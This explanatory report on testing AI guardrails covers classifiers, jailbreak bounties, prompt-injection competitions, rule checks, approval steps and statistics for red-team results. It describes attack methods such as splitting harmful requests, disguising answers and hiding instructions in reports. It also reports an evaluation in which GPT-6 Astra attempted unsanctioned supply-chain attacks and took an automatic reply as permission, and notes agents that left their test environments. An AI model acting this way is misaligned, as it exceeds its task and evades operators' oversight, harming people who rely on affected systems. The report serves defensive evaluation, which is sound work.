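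To measure "half the detail", the testers had an AI model list the points that a useful answer to each question should contain, and a grader counted how many of them each answer covered. The unguarded model's score set the standard. Without that score, the testers would know that some text had got through but not whether it was useful.

One of the attackers' reports at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error elsewhere in the system let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. A developer who saw only the final text might have blamed the classifier and spent weeks retraining it.

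A tester can also make the opposite mistake and credit the classifier with a refusal that came from the model itself, as in the examples of the inbox filter and the closed breaker. A testbed should therefore record, for each attempt, the input classifier's score, everything the model wrote, the point at which the output classifier acted, and what the user received. For the substation question, the utility's testers would have to insist that the vendor provide all of this, because the assistant's screen shows only what the user received.

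#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking Anthropic's older design, and found two kinds of attack that got through. One kind split up a harmful request so that the input classifier missed it. The other disguised the answer, sometimes succeeding because the output classifier checked the answer without the question. Both kinds tended to make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a hard science test, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A tester who counts only bypasses would rate those two attacks as equally serious.

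The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to bypass than the old pair but took 50% more compute to run. The team then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score. The probability of harm is p = σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

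Training the probe is harder, because each training example carries one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. If an answer turns dangerous in its third paragraph, a naive training method would teach the probe to flag the two harmless paragraphs before it as well. The team therefore concentrated the training on the parts of each exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger a flag.

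About 5.5% of real traffic scores high enough on the probe to go to the second stage, a classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if the guarded model's answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions each scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

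| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries sent | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in cost. The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older design in this table added about as much as the 2025 system did.

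The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, which didn't answer all eight questions. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced one or two such attacks, and at the oldest design's rate about four, so a count of one could be luck. Bounty results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak for the two-stage design that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

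The refusal figures need similar care. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate is slightly below 0.05%.

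An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so a chemist could be wrongly refused much more often than the average user, who is asking for help with an email. The utility should test the vendor's classifier on its engineers' questions about faults and relays, because these are the harmless questions that a classifier trained to spot sabotage is most likely to flag.

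The probe also makes outside testing harder. It works on the activations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders need the developer's help to test it. A new model needs a new probe and a new test. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both attacked versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper doesn't give their results separately.

OpenAI added activation-based classifiers to Sol and to Terra, the mid-sized model in the GPT-5.6 family. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Because this figure counts activity that is only potentially harmful, a classifier that is far too cautious can also reach it. OpenAI admits that the change can hinder harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

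### Account checks and bans

An attacker can spread a harmful project over many conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. OpenAI therefore uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It also reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for users it trusts. A developer can ban users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers.

Measures that flag or ban users are probably the hardest to reproduce in a testbed, because they depend on a user's history. Testers need the developer's actual rules for flagging and banning, and invented users with weeks of believable conversations, including innocent people whose jobs lead them to ask alarming questions. For the unguarded comparison, testers use the same set of users with the rules switched off.

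Most red-team results leave out the effect of banning users. A customer who sent Anthropic's classifiers tens of thousands of attacks would presumably lose the account long before finding one that worked, so tests of the classifiers alone may well understate the protection. The size of the difference depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If a developer bans a user after 100 flagged attempts and an attacker needs 200,000, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. Opening that many is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but close to impossible if each requires a passport.

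The utility is unusually well placed because it knows all of its operators by name and strangers cannot open accounts. But an angry employee would already have an account, and that employee's questions about substations would look much like everyone else's.

### What UK AISI found when it attacked whole systems

UK AISI's red team calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and reliably gets answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without guardrails. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

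Every system failed, so the useful comparison is how much work each failure took. The AI Security Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's guardrails in 10 minutes using a technique that was already public, and the model then complied 98% of the time. Breaking the second model's guardrails took more than seven hours and a new technique, and that model then complied 89% of the time. The institute reports this as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time required.

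The difference is large, but it comes from a single pair of unnamed models in one of the best-defended categories, so it doesn't establish a trend. The institute also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because a model can comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

Protection also varied between models and between types of malicious request. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took half an hour on one company's model and about ten times as long on another's. On a single model, finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of malicious request. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them directly.

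Guardrails for biology are ahead for two reasons. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies strengthened their guardrails in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. UK AISI adds that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without frustrating users. Questions about substation faults are harder to block because operators need to ask them as part of their job. A utility can therefore learn very little about a model's guardrails against sabotage from a vendor's strong results on biological weapons.

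OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described as the company's strongest safeguards so far. According to The Decoder, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes needed for a non-biological request in 2025, which suggests that protection had spread beyond biology, although the models and probably the requests were different.

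Hours of expert work may not remain a good measure for long, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, now measures the cost of an attack in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a test of 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

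That doesn't contradict UK AISI's finding that every system it had tested could be broken. FAR.AI used known techniques, while UK AISI's experts could invent new ones. Testers also define a universal jailbreak differently, so the same attack could count as universal for one and not for another. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry. Anthropic's strictest test in 2026 required all eight answers at half the level of detail an unguarded model would give.

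The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a graded scale instead, at least for cyber-attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the draft puts most weight on what an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that yields nothing new scores zero on that measure, however many requests it works on.

### Open-weight models and missing knowledge

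Almost none of these guardrails protect an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers or an account. A little further training removes the refusals, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. In UK AISI's comparison, an open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

Open-weight models also limit what guardrails on closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Someone blocked by a guardrail on the best closed model may therefore have to wait only a few months to get similar help from a model without one. The institute argues that the delay is still worth having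 because it gives defenders time to prepare.

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, leaving nothing for an attacker to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The work came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and UK AISI, to which seven of the ten researchers belonged. A government body therefore helped develop this guardrail as well as attack it.

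The team filtered the training data in two stages. They first used a program to search every document for terms connected with dangerous biology. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed without further checks. The team then used a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

A tester can't switch this guardrail off, because the unguarded version is a separate model trained on the unfiltered text. The team had to train that model from scratch, with the same 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the same amount of text. This gave a clean comparison, but the models were small. For a leading commercial model, a second full training run would be so expensive that a developer seems very unlikely to pay for one just to test a filter.

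It was also hard to measure what the models didn't know. The team used a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, and found that always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could therefore look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. The team removed questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general abilities.

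The team then tested whether tampering could teach the filtered models what had been left out of their training data. It trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps. Earlier guardrails for open-weight models had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. They also still lacked the missing knowledge after the team retrained them on harmless encyclopedia text, as an ordinary customer might. A rival method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working.

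Each of those attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, much more than earlier guardrails could withstand. That wouldn't stop a well-funded group, which could train for longer and on better material.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if it is supplied later. The filtered models answered well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this matters less than it might seem, since someone who can find the text could also read it without the model. They also see a use for the weakness in closed models, where a developer could let the filtered model draw on a library of sensitive material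 only for trusted users.

The utility couldn't use filtering against sabotage in any case. Its assistant needs information about how substations fail to help operators keep them running, and that same information would answer much of what a saboteur would ask.

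## Testing guardrails on what an agent does

Screening what the control-room assistant reads and writes is less effective once the assistant can operate equipment. "Open breaker 12" is usually a routine command, and a classifier given only those words can't detect when the command would cut power to a hospital.

Guardrails for agents have to control actions as well as words. Some harm comes from a series of steps that are each harmless alone. Suppose three power lines feed a town, and the assistant takes one out of service for an inspection, then another an hour later. The grid could have coped with either outage alone, but with both, the last line overloads and the town loses power. Harm can also come from a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a contractor's report, even when the operator's request is innocent. The assistant can also exceed its task without any attack, for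 example by switching off a sensor when an operator only asked it to clear the alarm that the sensor raised.

### Permissions and fixed rules

The simplest guardrail is to withhold a tool. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), NIST notes that some organisations already apply the principle of least privilege to their agents, giving each one only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises reports needs to read the inbox, but it doesn't need an account on the switching system. Without that account, it can't open a breaker, whatever instructions a report contains.

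To test a permission limit, testers can use the assistant's own credentials to try every action it shouldn't be able to perform. They should also look for indirect routes, such as a reporting tool that can also run other programs. A sentence in the assistant's instructions telling it not to touch the breakers isn't a permission limit, because the model can disregard it.

The utility will eventually want the assistant to switch equipment, and will then need rules for how it does so. When an agent uses a tool, it sends a tool call, a short structured command that names the tool and gives details such as which breaker to open. Ordinary software can check the call before it reaches the equipment and reject it if it breaks a rule. To prevent the two-line blackout, the software must check the state of the grid as well as the call, or it will allow both steps.

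*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls these checks "symbolic guardrails" and investigates how many of an agent's rules they can enforce. To write one, a programmer needs a rule specific enough to check. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks the paper reviewed, 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

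The team then studied three benchmarks in detail. τ²-Bench tests a customer-service agent on tasks such as airline bookings, CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench tests an assistant that works with medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety rules of its own, so the team generated some with AI models. This makes its results weaker evidence of what a hospital would require.

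Across the three, software could enforce 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. Most of these needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five needed the more demanding methods, which enforce an order of tool calls or track where a piece of information came from. The rules software couldn't enforce were about tone, invented facts, common sense and the order of steps in a conversation, such as getting a customer's details before those of the trip. Software also can't reliably decide whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. For the utility, "never open a breaker without approval" would make a good rule, but "avoid unnecessary risks" would be too vague for software to enforce.

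Hong and colleagues also ran agents with and without the checks. The table gives their results for agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Rules that software can enforce | Runs that broke such a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
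| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

All of these agents had the rules in their instructions and still broke them in at least a fifth of runs. Better models break rules less often. GPT-4o, an older model, broke a rule in 52% of the airline runs. But even with GPT-5, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of runs when simulated users tried to manipulate it.

More surprisingly, the checks didn't make the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a rejected call comes back with an explanation, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. The improvement on the airline tasks could be chance. The improvement on the medical tasks is clear only in comparison with agents given eight specific tools. Agents with the benchmark's original, more general tools completed 64% of tasks, and the difference between that and the checked agents'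 67% could also be chance. The checks seem to have done no visible harm, and to have helped on the in-car tasks.

The paper lists violations as 0% with the checks on, but the team didn't measure this. The count has to be zero because the software rejects every call that breaks one of its rules. The figure also covers only the rules that the team programmed, which were 23 of the 34 for the medical agent.

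A testbed would have to attack the checks too. In the airline example, the software compares the ticket's owner with a customer ID that the agent supplies. A hijacked agent might supply the owner's ID and pass the check, unless the software gets the ID from a separate login. The utility has the same problem if its rule relies on the assistant's report of whether the second line is in service, rather than on readings from the grid.

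### Separating instructions from reading matter

Fixed rules can't stop a hijacked assistant from doing something harmful that the rules allow. Ideally, the hidden instruction would never influence the assistant's plans. Some developers try to prevent this influence by training the model to prioritize its operator's instructions over any text it reads. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the same model still reads both, so a hidden instruction could still influence it.

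A stricter design splits the work between two models. The first receives only the operator's request and writes the plan, for example to read today's reports and add each fault to the maintenance list. The second reads the reports, but it has no tools and can return only an equipment name and a fault code. An instruction hidden in a report therefore reaches only the second model, which can't act on it. Hong and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system that separates control flow from data flow in this way, and FIDES, which tracks how trustworthy and how confidential each piece of information is.

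The attacker can still submit false data. A report of an invented fault, for example, contains no instruction but could put a healthy transformer on the maintenance list. The split also blocks a contractor's legitimate instructions along with the hostile ones, which makes some honest work harder. Testers should therefore try false data as well as hidden instructions, and check that legitimate notes still have their effect.

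Most agents rely on the model to ignore hostile text, and a public competition in 2025 tested how well that works. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it from 8 March to 6 April, with UK AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models in 44 scenarios, with simulated tools for areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these got an agent to violate its policy. An automated judge scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American institutes were available for appeals.

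Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked much better than attacks typed into the chat. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, though each session could include many attempts. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words or leaked information, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This is a problem for the utility, because it can vet the people who type requests to its assistant more easily than everyone who might send it a report.

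The attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker could prepare on one vendor's model and then attack another's. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Most models violated their policy on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries.

Gray Swan's next competition used only hidden instructions and had a stricter test for success, which also required the agent to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the earlier competition's 27.1% to show progress, because the scenarios, the definition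 of success and the unit of counting all changed.

It's hard to tell from the 0.5% rate how often attacks would succeed against a real inbox. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they wanted to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. At 0.5%, someone who can send 200 reports should expect about one success, if the attempts are comparable to those in the competition.

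Gray Swan now repeats the exercise with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and names UK AISI and its American counterpart as partners. Between rounds, testers can use NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which is free code for research on agent hijacking (NIST's term for a successful injection) and defences against it. A utility could use that code to run known attacks on the vendor's assistant, but NIST found in its experiments that testers also need to adapt their attacks to each new system.

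### Human approval

The vendor also promised that the assistant would never open a breaker without a person's approval. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees.

The later competition is useful here because it required attackers to hide the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction causes the assistant to mark an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user has no reason to doubt the summary. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users could in principle find the manipulation in the agent's tool call records, but that these are usually too long and complicated for a person to inspect.

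If the assistant writes its own approval requests, a hijacked assistant can describe opening a breaker as a routine sensor reset. Hong and colleagues count user confirmation as an enforceable rule only if ordinary software triggers it, so that the model can't skip it. The software should also write the request from the tool call, and state which breaker will open, what it feeds and what will lose power.

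Even an accurate request doesn't help if the operator approves it without reading it. An operator who confirms 100 harmless requests in a shift will probably read the next one less carefully. So testers need real operators, a realistic workload and a few harmful requests among the routine ones, and they should record how many harmful ones the operators approve. They should also record how long each decision takes, because a careful check could cause damage by delaying an urgent switching operation. The competition had no human approval step, so the number of successful attacks an alert operator would have stopped can't be determined from its figures.

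### Interlocks and physical harm

An interlock is a mechanism at the equipment that prevents a dangerous combination of actions. In many substations, for example, an interlock stops anyone from opening a disconnector (a switch that isn't built to interrupt a heavy current) until the circuit breaker beside it is open. The interlock works the same way regardless of how a report is worded or who sent the command.

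Interlocks protect only against the combinations their designers anticipated. They mainly protect the equipment and the people near it, so an interlock might well let the assistant black out a town as long as it operated the switches in the right order. A tester can do most of the work without the model, by sending the forbidden commands straight to the equipment or to an accurate copy, such as Idaho's test grid. The tester should then check whether the assistant can change the interlock's settings, because if it can, a hijacked agent could switch the interlock off.

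In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether an attack ended in physical harm, which most guardrail tests leave out. An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body such as a robot. The team built a simulated household robot and tested six guardrails on it in turn, keeping everything else the same. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which covered risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning and were disguised with five kinds of jailbreak. They tested no interlocks, because the robot existed only in a simulator.

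For each guardrail, the team reports a bypass rate, the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened, and how often the harmful outcome occurred in the simulated house, called the completed-harm rate here. Where possible, the simulator determined whether the outcome had occurred from the final state of the objects. In the other cases, an AI judge decided from the record of the robot's actions. The table shows averages over the five kinds of attack, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions and the guardrails reading text only.

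| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Completed-harm rate | Running time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 48% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 40% | 20% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 33% | 20% | Under 1 second |
| MADRA | The instruction, debated by several AI agents | 22% | 13% | 10 seconds |
| RoboGuard | The whole plan | 82% | 24% | 8 seconds |
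| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 80% | 36% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with help from an AI model | 7% | 6% | 23 seconds |

RoboSafe blocked about 93% of hostile instructions but also 91% of safe ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% when it had no guardrail. Llama Guard stopped only 60% of attacks, but its result was much more useful because it wrongly blocked under 3% of safe instructions.

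The paper's overall ranking puts that version of Llama Guard first and RoboSafe last, but it does so by giving five measures equal weight. A utility that fears a blackout far more than a delay would weight them differently. (It might also take note of an odd finding about cameras. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera view along with the instruction, its bypass rate rose from 40% to 54%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary household scene made the instruction seem more innocent.)

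When an attack that a guardrail misses causes no harm, the guardrail may not deserve the credit. The robot caused harm in only 48% of attacks when it had no guardrail, perhaps because the model refused the others or the robot failed to carry them out. AgentSpec missed 80% of attacks, and 36% of all attacks ended in harm. That is about 45% of the attacks it missed, close to the rate for the unguarded robot. A more competent robot would presumably cause harm in more of the missed attacks, even with the same guardrail.

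RoboGuard's results are harder to explain. Attacks bypassed it 82% of the time, but only 24% of attacks ended in harm. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboGuard's ability to send a dangerous plan back for revision. That explanation doesn't fit easily with their definition of a bypass as an attack in which the guardrail never intervened, unless they counted some revised plans as bypasses.

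A detected attack can still do harm. For one of the five kinds of attack, RoboSafe's completed-harm rate (4.35%) was slightly higher than its bypass rate (4.01%). The difference is a single episode, but it means that the guardrail intervened at least once without preventing the harm. A guardrail that checks each action may intervene only after the robot has carried out the earlier ones. If the assistant has already opened the first of two breakers, the testers need to know whether stopping it there leaves the grid safe.

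### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether agents go beyond their task when no attacker is involved. It designed the test after several agents, including some of its own, had left their test environments and reached real systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise against specified targets. Its notes showed that everything it had tried had failed, and it appeared to have internet access that nobody had mentioned. In fact, another AI model was simulating the computers, the internet and the people on it, so the agent could do no real damage.

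The testers examined whether the agent would attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

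UK AISI had an AI model write 100 scenarios with guidance on what would bring out this behaviour, so the 29% isn't an estimate of how Astra behaves in ordinary use. Astra also detected some flaws in the simulation, which the institute thinks may have contributed to its actions. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests, and that it resists prompt injection better. Both accounts could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday work but worse when it is stuck on a hard problem and a way out is available.

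Even so, the details are a strong argument for guardrails outside the model. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone wrong, the testers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The vendor of the control-room assistant should include a sentence like that, but four attacks in 49 runs is far too many for a utility to rely on it alone. A network limit that blocked everything outside the exercise would have applied to all 49 runs, however Astra interpreted its instructions.

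The approval step failed in a way the utility could easily reproduce. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after reasoning that the message was probably automatic. If the utility's night shift leaves a request unanswered, the breaker should stay closed.

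UK AISI disabled the classifiers that normally run with Astra, which are meant to block harmful cyber activity before it starts, to see what the model would do on its own. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but the test couldn't measure their block rate because they never ran. For the same reason, the 29% and 6% can't be used to rank the two products as customers receive them.

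To measure the classifiers, the institute would have to rerun the same scenarios with the classifiers on and record the step at which they intervened, because a block on the final delivery would come after the agent had created false identities and misled the people who run the project. The utility would also need its own scenarios, because a classifier trained to recognise cyber-attacks might not flag an authorised assistant opening the wrong breaker.

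## Measuring how well a guardrail works

After running an assistant with a guardrail off and then on, testers compare the two sets of logs. They need several measures, because a guardrail may catch attacks that would have failed anyway, or prevent harm only by blocking nearly everything.

In an example with invented figures, testers send the utility's assistant 400 hostile reports and 2,000 ordinary ones, once with the inbox filter off and once with it on.

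| Measure | Formula | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Hostile attempts the guardrail failed to stop ÷ all hostile attempts | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% |
| Completed-harm rate, filter off | Hostile attempts that ended in harm ÷ all hostile attempts | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% |
| Completed-harm rate, filter on | The same | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |
| Guardrail effect | Completed-harm rate without the guardrail − rate with it | 50% − 5% = 45 percentage points |
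| False refusal rate | Legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests | 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3% |
| Loss of usefulness | Share of legitimate tasks completed without the guardrail − share with it | 90% − 87.5% = 2.5 percentage points |
| Delay | Average time per task with the guardrail ÷ average time without it | 5 seconds ÷ 4 seconds = 1.25 |
| Cost | Cost per task with the guardrail − cost without it | 0.6 cents − 0.5 cents = 0.1 cents |

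The filter stopped 360 attacks, but only 180 of them would have opened a breaker. With the filter off, the assistant ignored the planted instruction in half of the hostile reports, so 200 attacks did harm. With the filter on, 20 did. A vendor could truthfully advertise "360 attacks stopped", but a customer could easily conclude that the filter had prevented twice as much harm as it did.

The guardrail effect also depends on how good the attacks are. If they had worked 4% of the time with the filter off, even a perfect filter would have had an effect of only 4 percentage points. Testers should therefore publish the completed-harm rates with and without the guardrail, along with the difference.

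The filter held back 60 ordinary reports, but the assistant completed only 50 fewer tasks, because it would have got the other ten wrong anyway. The loss of usefulness can also be negative. Some of the agents Hong and colleagues tested completed more tasks with rule checks than without them.

Wang and colleagues measured delay as the same kind of ratio in their household-robot test, so a result of 1 means no delay. But an average can hide a few long waits, and for an emergency command to open a breaker, the slowest 1% of cases may matter most. A tally of the resources a guardrail uses should include people's time as well as computing. Someone has to read the 60 reports that the filter held back, which takes two hours at two minutes each.

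### Bypasses and false refusals

The bypass rate alone doesn't show how well a filter works. The utility's filter has a bypass rate of 10%, but so would a broken filter that held back nine in ten reports at random. The utility's filter is better only because its false refusal rate is 3%, while the broken filter's would be 90%.

A vendor can lower either rate by moving the filter's threshold, but doing so raises the other. The table shows one illustrative filter at three settings.

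| Setting | Bypass rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 20% |
| Medium | 10% | 3% |
| Lenient | 25% | 0.5% |

A vendor could advertise a 2% bypass rate and a 0.5% false refusal rate, both from genuine tests but measured at different settings, so no customer could get both at once. The utility should ask for both rates at the setting it will use.

An operator can choose the threshold based on how many alarms its staff can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the threshold using only scores on harmless activity, because the operator can then control the false-alarm rate however common misuse is. This suits the utility, which has thousands of ordinary reports and perhaps no examples of real attacks.

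The method can fail when scores are coarse. Suppose the filter scores reports from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of ordinary reports a 10. Any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 2% of ordinary reports. If the staff can review only 1%, the utility needs a filter with finer scores.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If the filter stops all 300 hostile reports in a test, its measured bypass rate is zero, but its true rate could still be about 1%.

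If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of seeing no bypass in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, that comes to about 5% for 300 trials, so a filter that lets one attack in 100 through would pass this test about one time in 20. Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off, which gives a simple approximation called the rule of three:

highest plausible bypass rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent trials with no bypass

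To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 299 as the exact number of trials for a 1% rate.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If the question is whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on AdvBench lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure favours the lower rate, since a system that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. People can therefore learn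 a good deal about common failures from a test set of ordinary size, but almost nothing about rare ones. Kaur concludes that when a harm is rare enough, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

These estimates depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 hostile reports and ran each one ten times. If the filter treats the same report the same way every time, they have 30 independent trials, not 300, and the true bypass rate could be nearly 10%. Testing 300 rewordings of one attack has much the same weakness.

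NIST's 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider population are less certain, because a different selection of questions might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's questions even when there is no clear difference between them on the wider population.

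For the filter, the equivalent distinction is between the bypass rate on the 400 reports the testers wrote and the rate on all similar reports, which is the one the utility cares about. Running each report more times improves the estimate for that report, but the testers need more varied reports to learn how the filter treats ones they didn't write. Even then, the estimate covers only reports similar to those in the test, and an attacker has good reason to write a different kind.

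Measured rates above zero are uncertain too. If 40 of 400 attacks get through, the true rate is plausibly between about 7% and 13%. If 4 of 40 get through, the measured rate is still 10%, but the plausible range is about 4% to 23%. A vendor's lead of five percentage points over a rival would mean little in a test of 40 attacks.

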